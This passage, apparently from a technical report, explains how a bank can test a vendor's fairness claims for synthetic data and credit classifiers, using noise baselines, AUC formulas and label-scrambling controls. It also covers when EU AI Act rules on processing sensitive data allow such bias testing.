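The average can also hide unstable individual decisions. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023), models with fairness corrections gave more arbitrary scores than uncorrected ones, and for some people the prediction could change with the random seed used in training. Two classifiers with the same gap may therefore approve different women. The bank can measure this by counting applicants whose decision changes between seeds.

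### Look for classifiers that give everyone the same answer

A classifier that gives everyone the same answer has no demographic parity or equal opportunity gap, and its accuracy may still be high if most people have the same label. A private version of DECAF's GAN produced tables that led to such classifiers in nearly half its runs.

The bank should look at the approval rates and the AUC together. A classifier that approves 2% of men and 1% of women has a gap of only 0.01, although men are twice as likely to get a loan. Its AUC could still be high, as it was with PrivBayes's version of Adult. A classifier that approves people more or less at random can have normal approval rates but an AUC near 0.5.

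The error-rate gap, by contrast, would rise from zero to 0.20 if the classifier refused everyone in the earlier example of 200 test applicants, because those refusals would be wrong for 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

### Compare the gain with the effect of noise

Between a useful classifier and a useless one, the gap shrinks gradually. Suppose the bank picks a share q of the predictions at random and replaces each with a coin flip that comes up "approve" with probability c, whatever the applicant's sex. A group's approval rate changes from r to

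r′ = (1 − q)r + qc

The term qc is the same for men and women, so it cancels in the difference:

r′_m − r′_w = (1 − q)(r_m − r_w)

Replacing half of a classifier's predictions with fair coin flips halves the gap in approval rates. In the example with 200 applicants, the approval rates would change from 60% and 40% to 55% and 45%, which reduces the gap from 0.20 to 0.10, and accuracy would fall from 76% to 63%. The equal opportunity gap also halves, because the same formula holds among the applicants whom the officers approved. A correction should therefore count as a fairness gain only if it reduces the gap by more than coin flips would for the same loss of accuracy.

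Chen and colleagues used a benchmark called Fairea. It replaces 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of a classifier's predictions with the more common label, and plots the fairness and performance of each result. A correction passes if its fairness gap is smaller than that of the altered classifier with the same performance. Reweighing did best on real data, where it passed or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of cases. It worsened both in 12% of cases, compared with an average of 25% across all 17 corrections. Fairea doesn't work for the gap in error rates between groups, because replacing predictions with a single label can increase that gap.

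The same test can be applied to Vero and colleagues' results on Adult. With real data, their classifier had an accuracy of 85.4% and a gap of 0.18, while always giving the same answer would yield about 76% accuracy and no gap. TabFairGAN reached 79.8% accuracy with a gap of 0.02, whereas adding noise until accuracy fell to that level would leave a gap of 0.07. CuTS reached 82.1% with a gap of 0.01, whereas noise would leave 0.12 at that accuracy. Both generators pass easily, but DECAF fails because it was less accurate than constant answers.

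Accuracy is a crude measure on a table where most labels are the same, so it helps to have a version for AUC. This time, the bank replaces a share q of the scores with those of randomly chosen applicants. Let A be the original AUC and b the share of positive cases. To find the new AUC, compare a positive case with a negative one:

- If both keep their scores, which has probability (1 − q)², the positive case ranks higher with probability A.
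- If only the negative case gets a random score, the probability is (1 − b)A + b/2. If only the positive case does, it is bA + (1 − b)/2. These two add up to A + 1/2, and each situation has probability q(1 − q).
- If both get random scores, which has probability q², the probability is 1/2.

Adding these up gives (1 − q)A + q/2, so

AUC′ − 0.5 = (1 − q)(AUC − 0.5)

Noise therefore reduces the gap and the AUC's margin above 0.5 (random guessing) by the same factor. If a correction lowers the AUC from 0.80 to 0.65, enough noise to cause the same drop would have halved the gap.

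The next table applies this formula to the edge cuts that Golob and colleagues tested on Adult. The results are rough because the inputs are averages over many runs.

| Generator family and cuts | AUC before → after | Gap before | Gap that noise would leave | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals-based, conditional fairness | 0.794 → 0.737 | 0.210 | 0.169 | 0.125 |
| Marginals-based, demographic parity | 0.794 → 0.640 | 0.210 | 0.100 | 0.103 |
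| Causal GAN, conditional fairness | 0.770 → 0.612 | 0.164 | 0.068 | 0.036 |
| Causal GAN, demographic parity | 0.770 → 0.535 | 0.164 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Causal diffusion, conditional fairness | 0.805 → 0.622 | 0.159 | 0.064 | 0.039 |
| Causal diffusion, demographic parity | 0.805 → 0.493 | 0.159 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Causal TabPFN, conditional fairness | 0.846 → 0.655 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| Causal TabPFN, demographic parity | 0.846 → 0.489 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.056 |

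The cuts for conditional fairness do better than noise in every family, though only slightly with TabPFN. The cuts for demographic parity do no better than noise, even with the marginals-based generators, whose AUC stayed well above 0.5. Comparing the cuts with zero puts them at a slight disadvantage, because chance keeps an average of absolute gaps above zero.

### The label-scrambling control

Golob and colleagues ran their own control in a larger study of 11 datasets. They scrambled labels in the synthetic data until the classifier's AUC had fallen by as much as it did with the cut, then measured how much the gap had narrowed. The table shows this narrowing as a share of the narrowing from the cut.

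| Generator | Demographic parity cuts | Conditional fairness cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Causal TabPFN | 98% | 82% |
| Causal diffusion | 96% | 75% |

With these two generators, a publisher could have produced almost the same gap as the demographic parity cuts by simply adding noise to the labels, so the small gap is not evidence that the cuts removed the right paths. The conditional fairness cuts did somewhat better, since noise accounts for only three-quarters to four-fifths of their effect.

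But the control doesn't prove that the cuts work by adding noise. If the columns that predict the label all depend on the protected attribute, even a correct cut for demographic parity leaves little predictive power. The result depends on whether the table also has predictive columns unrelated to that attribute. In the loan example used for DECAF, repayment history is unrelated to sex. The demographic parity cuts there reduce the gap from 0.48 to zero and accuracy from 72% to 60%. Replacing 55% of the predictions with fair coin flips would lower accuracy by the same amount but leave a gap of 0.22, so the cuts do much better than noise in this example.

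Scrambling labels may also be too harsh a comparison. Suppose it means shuffling the labels among a random share s of the rows. With enough training data, a person's predicted probability would then change from p to (1 − s)p + sp̄, where p̄ is the overall share of positive labels. On Adult, p̄ is 0.24. At s = 0.5, only people whose original probability was above 0.76 still reach a cutoff of 0.5, so the classifier makes far fewer positive predictions and the gap shrinks. Yet everyone keeps the same rank, so the AUC hardly changes. The cutoff may therefore remove most of the gap before scrambling lowers the AUC much. A fairer control would adjust the cutoff to keep the overall rate of positive predictions the same.

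Golob and colleagues report these percentages only for TabPFN and diffusion, not for the marginals-based generators that a publisher would probably use for a private release. A low AUC also doesn't show that the correction worked. Bhanot and colleagues found that corrections that reduced balanced accuracy more did not reliably produce fairer classifiers.

The bank can accept the vendor's claim if the gap on real applicants is below the limit the bank set in advance, even after allowing for the margin of error, and clearly smaller than the gap noise would leave at the same AUC. If the bank can't test on real applicants, it should treat the claim as unproven.

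### When EU law allows the use of sensitive data

Such a test requires knowing which group real people belong to. European data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The bank could therefore test for a gap between men and women under the ordinary rules, but would need a special legal basis to test for one between ethnic groups or between disabled and non-disabled applicants.

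Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to use special-category data to detect and correct bias. One condition was that bias detection and correction could not be "effectively fulfilled by processing other data, including synthetic or anonymised data". A provider is whoever develops the system or has it developed, and high-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

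The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) and moved the rule to a new Article 4a, which keeps this condition. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The use of the data must still be "strictly necessary". The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies had recommended this in a joint opinion in January 2026.

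Unlike the old rule, Article 4a also covers deployers, which use a system under their own authority, and providers and deployers of AI systems that are not high-risk. These organisations can rely on it only if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. A bank that uses another company's credit model could therefore check it for ethnic bias. The article permits these checks but doesn't require them.

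Anyone who relies on Article 4a must also:

- limit reuse of the data and protect them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation
- control and document who has access
- keep the data from other parties
- delete them once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- record why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough

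Article 4a doesn't specify how to show that synthetic data are not enough. The bank could show this most directly by correcting and testing with both kinds of data, but doing so would already use the sensitive records. It could instead begin with published results for similar generators and data. These results support using real records to detect bias more strongly than using them to correct it, because corrections fitted to good synthetic data can transfer to real data, but tests on synthetic people can miss much of the gap. The bank might then have to correct with synthetic records and keep the real ones for the final test, though this is only one reading of the article.

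Synthetic data don't avoid the problem entirely, because fitting a generator to a table with an ethnicity column itself uses sensitive data. Because of the ban on access by other parties, the bank probably couldn't send its test records to the vendor or an outside reviewer, but it could run their code on its own computers and send back the approval and error rates for each group. It would have to finish the repeated runs before the deletion deadline, since checking the classifier again later would require new records and a new justification.
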